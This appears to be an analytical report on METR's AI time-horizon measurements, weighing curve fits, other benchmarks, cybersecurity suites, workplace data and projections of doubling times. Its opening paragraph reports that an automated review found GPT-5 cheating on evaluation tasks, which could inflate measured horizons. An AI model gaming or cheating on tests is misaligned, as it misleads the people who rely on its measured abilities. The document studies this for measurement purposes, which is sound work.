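METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) says an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. If newer models cheat more often and reviewers miss some of it, the newest models' measured time horizons will be too long, and the error will grow with each release.

Rescoring every cheating run as a failure can also make a model's horizon too short, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. The true horizon is then somewhere between the estimate with all cheating runs counted as passes and the estimate with all of them counted as failures. These could be far apart for models near the top of the suite, where a few results can change the estimate a lot. Becker estimates that one task more or less could have put Opus 4.6 at eight hours or at 20.

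### The choice of curve

METR's curve also affects the estimate more as models approach the end of the suite. Barry showed this by changing every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The edited results were strictly better, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

This happens because METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. For an older model, many failures on longer tasks would keep the 50% point from moving much. Opus 4.6 had few such failures, and TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours.

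Saturation stretches the confidence intervals upwards for the same reason. Each bootstrap sample leaves out some tasks at random. If it leaves out most of the few long tasks that the model failed, the fitted curve may not cross 50% until 40 or 60 hours. Leaving out some of the successes lowers the estimate much less, because many others remain. Even for Opus 4.5, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

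Barry tried 11 other ways of calculating a horizon from success rates. One gives every model the same slope, another allows a 0.5% failure rate on even trivial tasks, and another is a moving average. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version with one slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

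We can put Barry's figures for Opus 4.6 into the growth calculation. The last column below keeps Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes because his changes mostly had smaller effects on older models.

| Treatment of Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | 3.2 months |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | 3.6 months |
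| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 3.9 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 4.0 months |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 months |
| The same, allowing for slips on trivial tasks | 5 h 9 min | 4.8 months |

The last row uses the lowest estimate in Barry's note, which is just below METR's confidence interval for the model, and still gives a doubling time of less than five months. A seven-month doubling time would require a horizon of about three hours. These calculations have the weaknesses of any two-model comparison, but they include the model whose horizon is most sensitive to measurement choices. Moss's reanalysis, which changed the method more thoroughly, also gave a doubling time of under five months when it assumed steady growth.

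The 80% horizon grows at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, but Kwa cautions that the two aren't independent, so one isn't a separate check on the other. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit a model's results on easy and hard tasks separately. A model that gets better at hard tasks can even end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

### Is a 30-minute task harder than a two-minute one?

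In their October 2026 analysis, Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI models on all 228 tasks in TH1.1 to test whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They replaced METR's equation with

logit p = α − β · f(log2 t)

Here α is a model's ability, β is the same for every model, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f be any smooth curve that never goes down. In a second version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, so one 20-minute task could be harder than another. That version also allowed for similarities within task families and between repeated runs.

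The fitted curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, using four measures of error and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both of their versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12. For most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes from all 26 models together.

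The flat stretch affects models with horizons of about two to 15 minutes, the GPT-4 generation. The new estimates for six of these models differed substantially from METR's, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Models crossed most of the stretch between May 2024 and February 2025, so trends that start in 2023 or 2024, including those behind METR's doubling times of 131 and 89 days, begin inside it.

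Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results suggests that the inflation in METR's published figures is small, even though one would expect those trends to be inflated. They plotted the abilities themselves, without converting them back into human time. After they shifted and stretched the scale to fit, the abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly better than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons.

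The reason seems to be that METR's straight line ignores the flat stretch. A correctly estimated horizon would rise quickly from two minutes to 30 minutes, while METR's estimate rises roughly in step with ability. METR's figures for the GPT-4 generation are therefore somewhat wrong as time horizons but good as a measure of ability. The flat stretch also explains less of the fast growth between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet than the shape of the curve would suggest.

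The growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has been above the flat stretch, and METR's curve and both alternatives are nearly the same for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

The time a task takes a human is still only a rough guide to its difficulty. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* redid METR's comparison of human time with models' average success rates, leaving out the one-step SWAA tasks. The slope barely changed, but R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51, so human time accounts for only about half of the variation in success rates among the longer tasks.

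The bigger worry is that something similar could happen at lengths Nguyen and Fithian couldn't examine. Their data stop at 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty must keep rising in a straight line beyond that. TH2 goes up to 200 hours. If a 100-hour task is hardly harder for an AI than a 30-hour one, horizons on TH2 could rise sharply after a modest gain in ability. The argument for superexponential growth implies the same thing, because it rests on the premise that long projects of different lengths need mostly the same skills. A doubling time of 3.6 months would then be correct for the time horizon but would exaggerate how fast the models were improving. Fitting the same kind of curve to TH2 could reveal a flat stretch, but so many of the human times are guesses that it would be hard to tell whether the tasks really were equally difficult or the guesses were wrong.

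## Do other tests and other kinds of work show the same rate?

Most other tests of programming, mathematics, science and cybersecurity give recent doubling times of between two and six months. A few abilities have grown more slowly than the seven-month rate. If the faster rate came only from something peculiar to METR's suite, such as bad guesses about how long its longest tasks take humans, it should disappear when other people write the tasks and estimate the times.

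### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR used existing benchmarks to compare time horizons across several fields. On software, mathematics and science questions, horizons were doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where an agent operates ordinary programs through the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving horizons grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

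Few benchmarks come with a human time for each task and a record of which tasks each model passed. Often there is only the model's overall score and a rough idea of how long the questions take people. METR therefore looked for the horizon that would produce that score. Its usual curve can be written as

logit p = β · log2(h/t)

where t is a task's human time and h is the model's horizon. Averaging p over the benchmark's whole spread of human times gives a predicted score, and h is adjusted until the prediction matches the real one.

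One score can't determine both h and β, so the slope has to be assumed. Suppose a third of a benchmark's questions take people five minutes, a third take 20 and a third take 80. One model scores 60% and a later one scores 90%:

| Assumed β | Horizon at a 60% score | Horizon at a 90% score | Doublings between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 36 minutes | 6.4 hours | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 32 minutes | 2.9 hours | 2.4 |

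Changing the assumed slope hardly affects the weaker model's horizon but more than doubles the stronger model's. In both rows, the stronger model's horizon is far longer than any question on the benchmark takes. If the two models came out a year apart, the doubling time would be 3.5 months with one slope and 4.9 with the other. A range of two to six months across benchmarks may therefore reflect the method as much as real differences between fields.

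The length of task that AI can complete can differ widely between kinds of work. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* describes OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People scored about 73% and the best AI systems a little over 40%, when the best horizon on METR's suite was about an hour. Yet AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

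A gap like that doesn't imply a slower rate. If horizons double every four months, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is about two years behind.

In self-driving, the horizon has not doubled faster than every seven months, but driving is a poor guide to agents that work at a computer. Driving has no separate tasks of different difficulty, so its horizon measures reliability at one repeated activity. If a car needs an intervention every m minutes on average, and one is equally likely at any moment, the car has an even chance of driving about 0.69 · m minutes without one, and that time is its horizon. The systems that drive cars are also not the language models in METR's trend.

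The comparison also came out before GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so it can't confirm the fast growth after mid-2025. It does support the view that METR's software tasks were not unusual up to then.

### Human times estimated by language models

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, from 2026, covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6 on WeirdML, a set of 17 unusual machine learning tasks. In one task, the model gets 1,000 samples of 512 points each. Some of the points in each sample trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns to recognise the shape and finishes within two minutes on a single graphics card.

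The benchmark's creator couldn't afford to time people on the tasks, so he asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 how long a median AI researcher would need, without AI help, to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%. He then counted each score level as a separate pass or fail, so a run that scored 80% passed the first three levels and failed the last two.

With these times, the best horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The doubling time was 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months.

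The human times are the weak point. The four models' estimates of them sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator had guessed the times for three tasks before looking at the models' answers. His guesses were a third as long as the models' for a score of 25% and an eighth as long for a score of 95%.

If the creator's guesses are right, the models overestimate times more for harder tasks, which makes growth look too fast. When he scaled all the times to match his guesses, the doubling time lengthened to 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.4 to 6.8. The whole interval is still below seven months, though the upper end is close, and the correction rests on one person's guesses about three tasks.

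The correction also widened a gap between score levels. GPT-5 already had shorter horizons at the high levels than at the low ones, so two levels with the same human time were not equally hard for the model. Lowering the human times for the high levels shortened those horizons further. The creator suggests the mismatch may arise because one task needs a clever insight and very little code, while another needs a lot of routine code and no insight. People might take equally long over both, but AI would have a large advantage on the second.

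WeirdML gives less support to the idea that growth sped up. The horizon doubled about every 3.8 months from GPT-4 to o1-preview in September 2024, and about every 6.5 months from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6. This apparent slowdown when reasoning models arrived depends partly on using o1-preview as the dividing point, and that model was unusually good for its date. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months earlier, to Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time was 4.6 months. With only a couple of earlier models to compare, WeirdML's creator saw no change of slope in 2024, which agrees with Epoch AI's finding that a single straight line predicted WeirdML V2 best.

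### Cybersecurity

METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so cybersecurity is less of a new domain than computer use. But other researchers have built separate cybersecurity suites and collected their own data on how long people take to complete the tasks.

An early study, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), applied METR's method to five benchmarks with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long. The horizon doubled about every five months but had reached only six minutes. It may be this short partly because many of the human times came from hacking competitions, which record the fastest team's time. Peters agreed with a commenter that this could explain much of the gap with METR's results. It wouldn't explain the growth rate unless the fastest teams had a larger lead over ordinary experts on long tasks than on short ones.

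*Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists the study's weaknesses, such as giving models only one attempt at each task, and announces an extension with Jack Payne. This line of work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit (Peters, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*). Lyptus then published a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It put the doubling time at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours.

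These studies are not two independent findings of a doubling time of about five months, because they share an author and disagree about the long-run average. Their estimates of task length are also inconsistent. Going from six minutes in mid-2025 to three hours in February 2026 would take a doubling about every month and a half, far faster than either study's trend. Most of that jump must come from the new tasks, human times and test conditions.

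The measured horizon also depends on how much text an agent is allowed to process. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon was 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. If the larger budget did not help the models of early 2024, growth since then would include another 1.8 doublings, and the doubling time would fall from 5.7 months to about four. The real effect is probably smaller, since the larger budget may help older models too. Lyptus thinks its figures understate the rate of progress.

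The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a third suite of tasks, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Models must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It caps every attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable.

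In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single release decides the trend. That range isn't a confidence interval, though, and it doesn't cover errors in the human completion times. AISI also applied the same 80% standard to METR's published results from o1-preview onwards and got a doubling time of 4.2 months.

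Three months earlier, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, which is slower than METR's original rate. AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but it seems more likely that the earlier estimate, which relied on fewer models, was too slow. If both estimates start with o1-preview, the earlier one implies 1.75 doublings by November 2025 and the later one implies 3.6 by February 2026. For both to be right, the horizon would have had to double almost twice in three months.

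Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the 4.7-month trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a faster trend, because its suite had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five, even with the token cap. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

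AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, in which a model attacks a simulated network, and it has built harder ones since April. By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range, in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. Zero Energy has stronger defences than the earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in, so this is a large gain in ability. But it can't be converted into a doubling time, because one range is effectively one task, and either a small or a large improvement could take a model from never solving it to always solving it.

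### Answers without written reasoning

Agents normally write out intermediate steps, try things and read the results. A June 2026 study instead tested models that had to answer without any written reasoning. The length of task they could complete this way doubled about once a year, with doubling times of 246 to 387 days (8 to 13 months) depending on the category of question. Even the fastest category took longer to double than METR's original seven months.

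This result doesn't contradict METR's figures for agents, because the test takes away something that agents are allowed to use. It does suggest that much of the growth comes from better use of written reasoning, tools and repeated attempts. Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold gain per year, five times the gain from doubling once a year. If the two rates were directly comparable, those improvements would have to account for the remaining factor of five. The tasks differ, so that factor is only a rough guide, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that growth changed when reasoning models arrived.

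### How much the agreement is worth

The first row of this table shows Kinniment and colleagues' results for METR's main suite. Horizons are at 50% success unless the table gives another rate.

| Domain | Period | Source of human times | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly software (TH2) | Recent models, to November 2026 | Mostly estimates | About 40 hours, as reported | 3.6 months (2.1–4.9) |
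| Software, mathematics and science questions | To mid-2025 | Timings or estimates for each benchmark | Varies by benchmark | 2–6 months |
| Computer use | To mid-2025 | Timings or estimates for each benchmark | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | To mid-2025 | Driving time | – | About 20 months |
| WeirdML | June 2023 to February 2026 | Four language models | 38 hours | 4.8 months (3.8–5.8) |
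| WeirdML, adjusted | June 2023 to February 2026 | The same, scaled to one person's guesses | About 5–13 hours | 5.7 months (4.4–6.8) |
| Cybersecurity, Peters | About 2020 to mid-2025 | Estimates, many based on the fastest teams | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| Cybersecurity, Lyptus | 2019 to early 2026 | Study with ten experts | About 3 hours | 9.8 months |
| Cybersecurity, Lyptus | 2024 to early 2026 | Study with ten experts | About 3 hours | 5.7 months |
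| Cybersecurity, AISI | Late 2024 to February 2026 | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months |
| No written reasoning | Published June 2026 | – | – | About 12 months (8–13 by category) |

The results from AISI and WeirdML are stronger evidence than another reanalysis of METR's data. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, for example, supports METR's calculation but uses the same tasks and runs, so it would share any mistake in METR's choice of tasks. Such a mistake couldn't affect AISI's suite or WeirdML, and both still give doubling times of less than five months.

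The recent estimates of the doubling time from outside METR run from 4.7 to 5.7 months, so they don't confirm METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. But they stop in February 2026, before many of the models behind that figure were released, so it is fairer to compare them with METR's 4.3 months for models from 2023 to 2025. The outside estimates are a little longer than that, and clearly shorter than seven months.

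Different suites can also share an error. AISI has only a few timings for its six longest tasks, and WeirdML has none for any task, so both rely at least partly on estimates. If people and language models both tend to overestimate how long hard work takes, all of these trends would be too steep. The WeirdML correction is slight evidence that language models overestimate. The suites also test many of the same models, so they can't show whether an unusually good run of releases made the last two years look faster than the underlying trend.

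A bigger limitation is that nearly all the doubling times in the table come from tasks that a program can score, and developers can train AI on such tasks. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that this is why reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, and that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Within software too, the very large tasks that Redwood Research describes AI completing have results that are easy and cheap to check. Agreement among cybersecurity, programming and mathematics is therefore good evidence about verifiable tasks, but much weaker evidence about other work.

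Among these domains, only the results for self-driving and for answers without written reasoning contradict the claim that task length now doubles faster than every seven months. Lyptus's doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 contradicts only the claim that growth was always this fast.

Work that depends on judgment may be another exception, but nobody has measured how fast models are improving at it. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show low ability at one date, which doesn't imply slow growth, since ability at computer use was also low but grew about as fast as ability at software.

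## Does the rate on benchmark tasks carry over to real work?

In the few workplaces that have published figures, AI agents complete much shorter tasks than they do on METR's task suite. It is much less clear whether task length is also growing more slowly at work. The most useful figures, from OpenAI, fit a doubling time of anywhere from about three to seven months.

As with computer use, a short horizon at work doesn't imply slow growth. Suppose an agent can do 40-hour tasks on a benchmark and two-hour tasks in an office, and both horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured on TH2. After a year, the agent can do roughly 400-hour tasks on the benchmark and 20-hour tasks in the office. The difference has grown from 38 hours to 380, but the benchmark horizon is still 20 times as long, and the office horizon still trails it by about 16 months. If the office horizon doubled only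 every seven months, the ratio would grow from 20 to about 60 over the same year. A growing ratio is therefore evidence of a slower rate at work, whereas the difference in hours grows even when the rates are equal.

### What METR's tasks leave out

METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to the agents and the people it times, since neither group knows the project beforehand. Most jobs aren't like this, as METR acknowledges on its results page. They usually involve dealing with other people, and no algorithm can score how well someone has done them.

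Kwa and colleagues list other ways their tasks are easier than real ones. Automatic scoring limits how open-ended a task can be. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and a single mistake rarely ruins the work. The files and systems it works on rarely change unless the agent changes them.

TH1.1 also had no tasks that involved back-and-forth with a person. Someone working on a three-year project gets feedback from a manager along the way. Even if an agent had a three-year horizon on tasks like METR's, we wouldn't know whether it could do that project with or without that feedback.

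Epoch AI's *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, written when the best agents had horizons of about an hour, asks why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. It uses examples from its author's inbox. The reply to an email about a possible job depended on whether he was interested and when he was free. Another email followed up on a conversation that no AI had heard. Models could already write a reasonable reply, but they lacked the information it depended on, and giving it to them might mean recording much of what people say at work.

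Better models alone won't remove this obstacle. The length of task that agents can complete at work could therefore lag behind benchmark results for years, then catch up quickly when a company gives its agents access to its records.

Many jobs also need better than a 50% success rate. Epoch AI estimated that an agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of less than a minute at 99%. With the slope of 0.6 that reproduces METR's usual results, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would have a 12-minute horizon at 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

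If the slope stays the same, though, the 99% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon. An employer who needs 99% reliability then has to wait for 7.7 more doublings, or a little over two years at 3.6 months each. The wait may be shorter where people are unreliable too. METR's baseliners succeeded in only about half their attempts at one-hour tasks, although many of those failures came from boredom, interruptions or missing expertise.

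### Messier tasks and work that needs judgment

To see how realism affects performance, Kwa and colleagues defined 16 "messiness" factors, such as scoring that isn't purely automatic or an environment that changes by itself. They counted how many applied to each task in their suite lasting a minute or longer. Agents did much worse on the messier tasks. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks there is a strong case for treating this as the main result of Kwa and colleagues' paper, because those tasks are closest to what software engineers do.

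Agents' success on the messier half is probably a better guide to how useful they were in 2025. But the 30% success rate reflects the length of the tasks as well as their messiness, and it can't show how fast agents were improving. Kwa and colleagues compared the two halves over time and found no sign that progress on the messier half was much slower or had levelled off. This is the most direct evidence that messiness lowers agents' success without changing how fast they improve. However, even METR's messier tasks are tidy compared with most office work, and the comparison ended with models from early 2025.

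METR reports that agents also do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is scored automatically. Code can pass every test and still be too badly written for a project to use.

Human review changes the growth rate only if the share of work that reviewers reject changes. Suppose they reject 40% of the work that passes the automatic tests. For half its work to be accepted, an agent must pass the tests 83% of the time, and with a slope of 0.6 its horizon under human review is about a sixth of its automatic one. If the share stays at 40%, both horizons double at the same rate. If it falls to 20% over a couple of years, the horizon under review gains 1.8 more doublings than the automatic one in that time. But if developers train models to satisfy automatic tests and the other qualities of the code don't keep up, the share could rise, and progress on real work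 would be slower than progress on the benchmark.

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in the November update useful, but Newsroom America reports some progress at this kind of work. METR rated models from a year ago "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That bar is apparently lower than usefulness to METR. Models have improved, but a doubling time can't be calculated from verbal ratings. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

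The length of task that agents can complete may well grow more slowly on real work, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply there. Epoch AI warned in April that the speed-up it had found might not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check.

### Witkin's objection to the human times

Witkin's main objection is to the people METR timed. METR recruited them mostly through its staff's professional networks, and he calculates that HCAST had only about three successful attempts per task. He also says that their pay of $50 to $100 an hour gave them a reason to work slowly, since only the fastest person on each task earned a speed bonus.

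The people METR timed were also new to the material. METR once found that the engineers who maintained its code resolved issues in it 5 to 18 times as fast as outside baseliners. Witkin gives the example of a task that takes a baseliner five hours and an engineer with more relevant expertise one hour. An agent that can sometimes do the task has replaced one hour of that engineer's work.

For a company deciding whether an agent can replace an experienced employee, METR's horizons may be several times too long.

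Readers of an earlier version replied that if all the times are too long in the same way, the growth rate is unaffected. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports them. Witkin answers that the errors aren't uniform. Nobody can do a very short task much faster than a baseliner, but a specialist might do a long one in a fraction of the time. Specialists' times would then rise less steeply from short tasks to long ones, and horizons based on them would double more slowly.

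GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours is five times what the seven-month rate predicts. For this effect to explain the difference, specialists' advantage over baseliners would have to be five times as large on 40-hour tasks as on one-hour tasks. In METR's comparison, the advantage differed more than threefold between issues, so a fivefold increase isn't absurd. But Witkin has no measurements showing that the advantage grows with task length.

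Some of Witkin's own evidence suggests the opposite error, that horizons are growing faster than measured. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin considers this strong evidence that the human times are inflated. But the inflation is proportionally greatest on short tasks, which matter most for the horizons of older models. If half of GPT-4o's nine-minute horizon was overhead, its horizon should be under five minutes. Horizons would then have doubled six times between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 instead of five, and the doubling time would fall from 3.7 months to 3.1.

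Witkin also worries that models had seen some of the tasks in training. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could check, 11 had public solutions and another 10 were public without solutions. METR's recalculation using only the private tasks suggests that such exposure matters little for most models.

Witkin concludes that "the METR graph cannot be saved". One reader replied that it clearly contains some information, and asked critics to predict exactly where the trend will fail. The same reader said some commentators had expected the trend not to hold outside software, and thought METR's later comparison of different domains had probably proved them wrong. Another reader accepted most of the criticism but thought people pay attention to the graph because its points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the exact horizons matter little. That is a good reply to Witkin's complaint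 about the level, but it doesn't answer his point about long tasks, because an error that grows steadily with length would leave the line straight and only make it steeper.

### OpenAI's record of its own research

Workplace data avoid many of these problems, because employees choose the tasks for their own reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports how often AI agents completed research tasks without human help. On tasks of two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

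METR's formula can turn this into a doubling time. If the tasks are equally long in both months, their length drops out, and the change in log odds depends only on the slope β and the agents' horizon h:

logit p(October) − logit p(March) = β · log2(h(October)/h(March))

The log odds of success were −1.21 in March and −0.16 in October, a rise of 1.05. Dividing that rise by β, the amount the log odds fall each time task length doubles, gives the number of doublings in seven months. We have to assume a value for β because we can't calculate it from OpenAI's two success rates. The last two columns of this table start from 23% in March and show the October success rates we would expect under two different doubling times.

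| Assumed β | Doublings in seven months | Doubling time | Predicted success, doubling every 7 months | Predicted success, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 months | 33% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.0 months | 35% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 months | 45% | 68% |

OpenAI's 46% is close to what METR's November rate would predict if β is 0.5 or 0.6, and almost exactly what the original seven-month rate would predict if β is 1.0.

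A value of 0.6 or lower seems more likely to me than 1.0 on the available evidence.

At OpenAI, agents' success seems to depend heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If the two groups of tasks were similar in length, their log odds of success differed by as much as a 16-fold difference in length would produce with a β of 0.6. When something other than length matters this much, success usually falls more gently as tasks get longer, which means a lower β and a shorter doubling time.

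The bigger problem is that, as OpenAI cautions, its staff changed what they delegated to agents over the period. Suppose agents always succeed on 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another. If the easier kind grows from a fifth of the delegated tasks to two fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. That is nearly half of the rise OpenAI reported. Subtracting those 11 points from October's 46% leaves 35%, which is what a seven-month doubling time predicts with a β of 0.6.

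The bias could equally go the other way, because people who come to trust an agent may give it harder work, which would keep the success rate down and hide some of the improvement. Spending may also have changed, and a company can raise the success rate by paying for agents to make more attempts. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents.

The calculation also assumes that OpenAI's "two to four hours" is human time. But in its account of an earlier OpenAI report, from September, Fortune (2026) describes tasks that took agents between four and eight hours. If the October figures also use agents' running time, they can't be used directly in METR's formula. An agent working at five times human speed would do 10 to 20 hours of human work in two to four hours, so the level would be several times higher than calculated. If agents got faster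 between March and October, tasks in that range would also represent more human work in October, and the rise in success would understate the agents' progress.

More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report needed at least one human intervention, so counting every success as independent work would greatly overstate what agents did alone. The Rundown AI notes that the September success charts also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If October's 46% success rate also excludes them, and a fifth of all outcomes were uncertain, the true rate could be from 37% to 57%.

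*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for one of its models, gives a more general assessment. It found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development while people remained involved, but that the whole process had not sped up significantly. This doesn't conflict with rapidly growing horizons. If agents take over the parts of a project that can be checked automatically, people still have to do the rest, so the whole project may finish only a little sooner.

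### Naam's case for a lower level and a slower rate

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the OpenAI and Google data to argue that the tasks agents can complete at work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests, that their length is growing much more slowly, and that the gap is widening every month.

He compares the levels of the horizons at 80% success. He estimates the METR horizon of the models in use from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and finds that it is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The last two ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

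Naam lists the objection that the ECI may not be the best measure for this. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon of 40 hours allows a rough check. METR's 80% horizons are usually about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, so Astra's would be about eight hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The 33-fold gap therefore looks reasonable. The 133-fold gap deserves less weight because it implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which would normally go with a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, over three times Astra's.

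The gap is also smaller at 50% success. If agents succeed on 46% of tasks that take people about three hours, their 50% horizon is roughly two and a half hours, and Astra's 40 hours is still about 16 times as long, or four doublings.

Impossible tasks, another objection on Naam's list, could explain why the gap is wider at 80%. METR checks that its tasks can be done, while an employee may ask an agent for something that nobody could do with the information provided. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, then with a β of 0.6 they would shorten the 50% horizon by a third and cut the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length. This could account for much of the 33-fold gap, but not all of it. A constant share of impossible tasks also wouldn't slow the growth of either horizon.

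An 80% horizon of about 10 minutes may be unreliable for another reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that agents' success rate barely changes across METR tasks that take between two and 30 minutes. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a small error in the measured success rate could move the 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

Naam's evidence for slower growth is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much less between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. If this continues, the ratio between benchmark and workplace horizons will grow, which would be evidence that workplace horizons are growing more slowly. But four months is a short period. With a β of 0.6, a success rate of 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks would imply 30% in June if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, and 38% if they doubled every seven. A modest change in which tasks staff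 delegated could easily produce that eight-point difference.

His estimate of the level is also hard to reconcile with slow growth. For agents to succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of three-hour tasks, β must be only about 0.4. If β was the same in March, the rise from 23% to 46% means a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's. Both results could be correct if agents improved a lot on long tasks and little on short ones, or if most of the improvement came before June. Either way, OpenAI's data don't show that agents' horizons grow slowly at every success rate.

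Some people reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If so, the best agents in any workplace could be better than Naam's figures suggest, but that can't explain the 33-fold gap, because that comparison uses the same models on both sides. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing success rates like OpenAI's. It said it redacted parts of METR's October assessment to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress.

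## How far can the trend be projected, and what could change it?

If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in July 2028. If it goes back to doubling every seven months, that will take until March 2030. Both dates start from the 40 hours reported for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. The number of months until the horizon reaches H hours is

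D · log2(H/h0)

where D is the doubling time and h0 is the current horizon. A working year is 50 times as long as 40 hours, which is 5.6 doublings. The table below also covers the two ends of the interval from Kinniment and colleagues. The last column assumes that the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Doubling time | 200 hours | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
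| 2.1 months | April 2027 | November 2027 | April 2028 |
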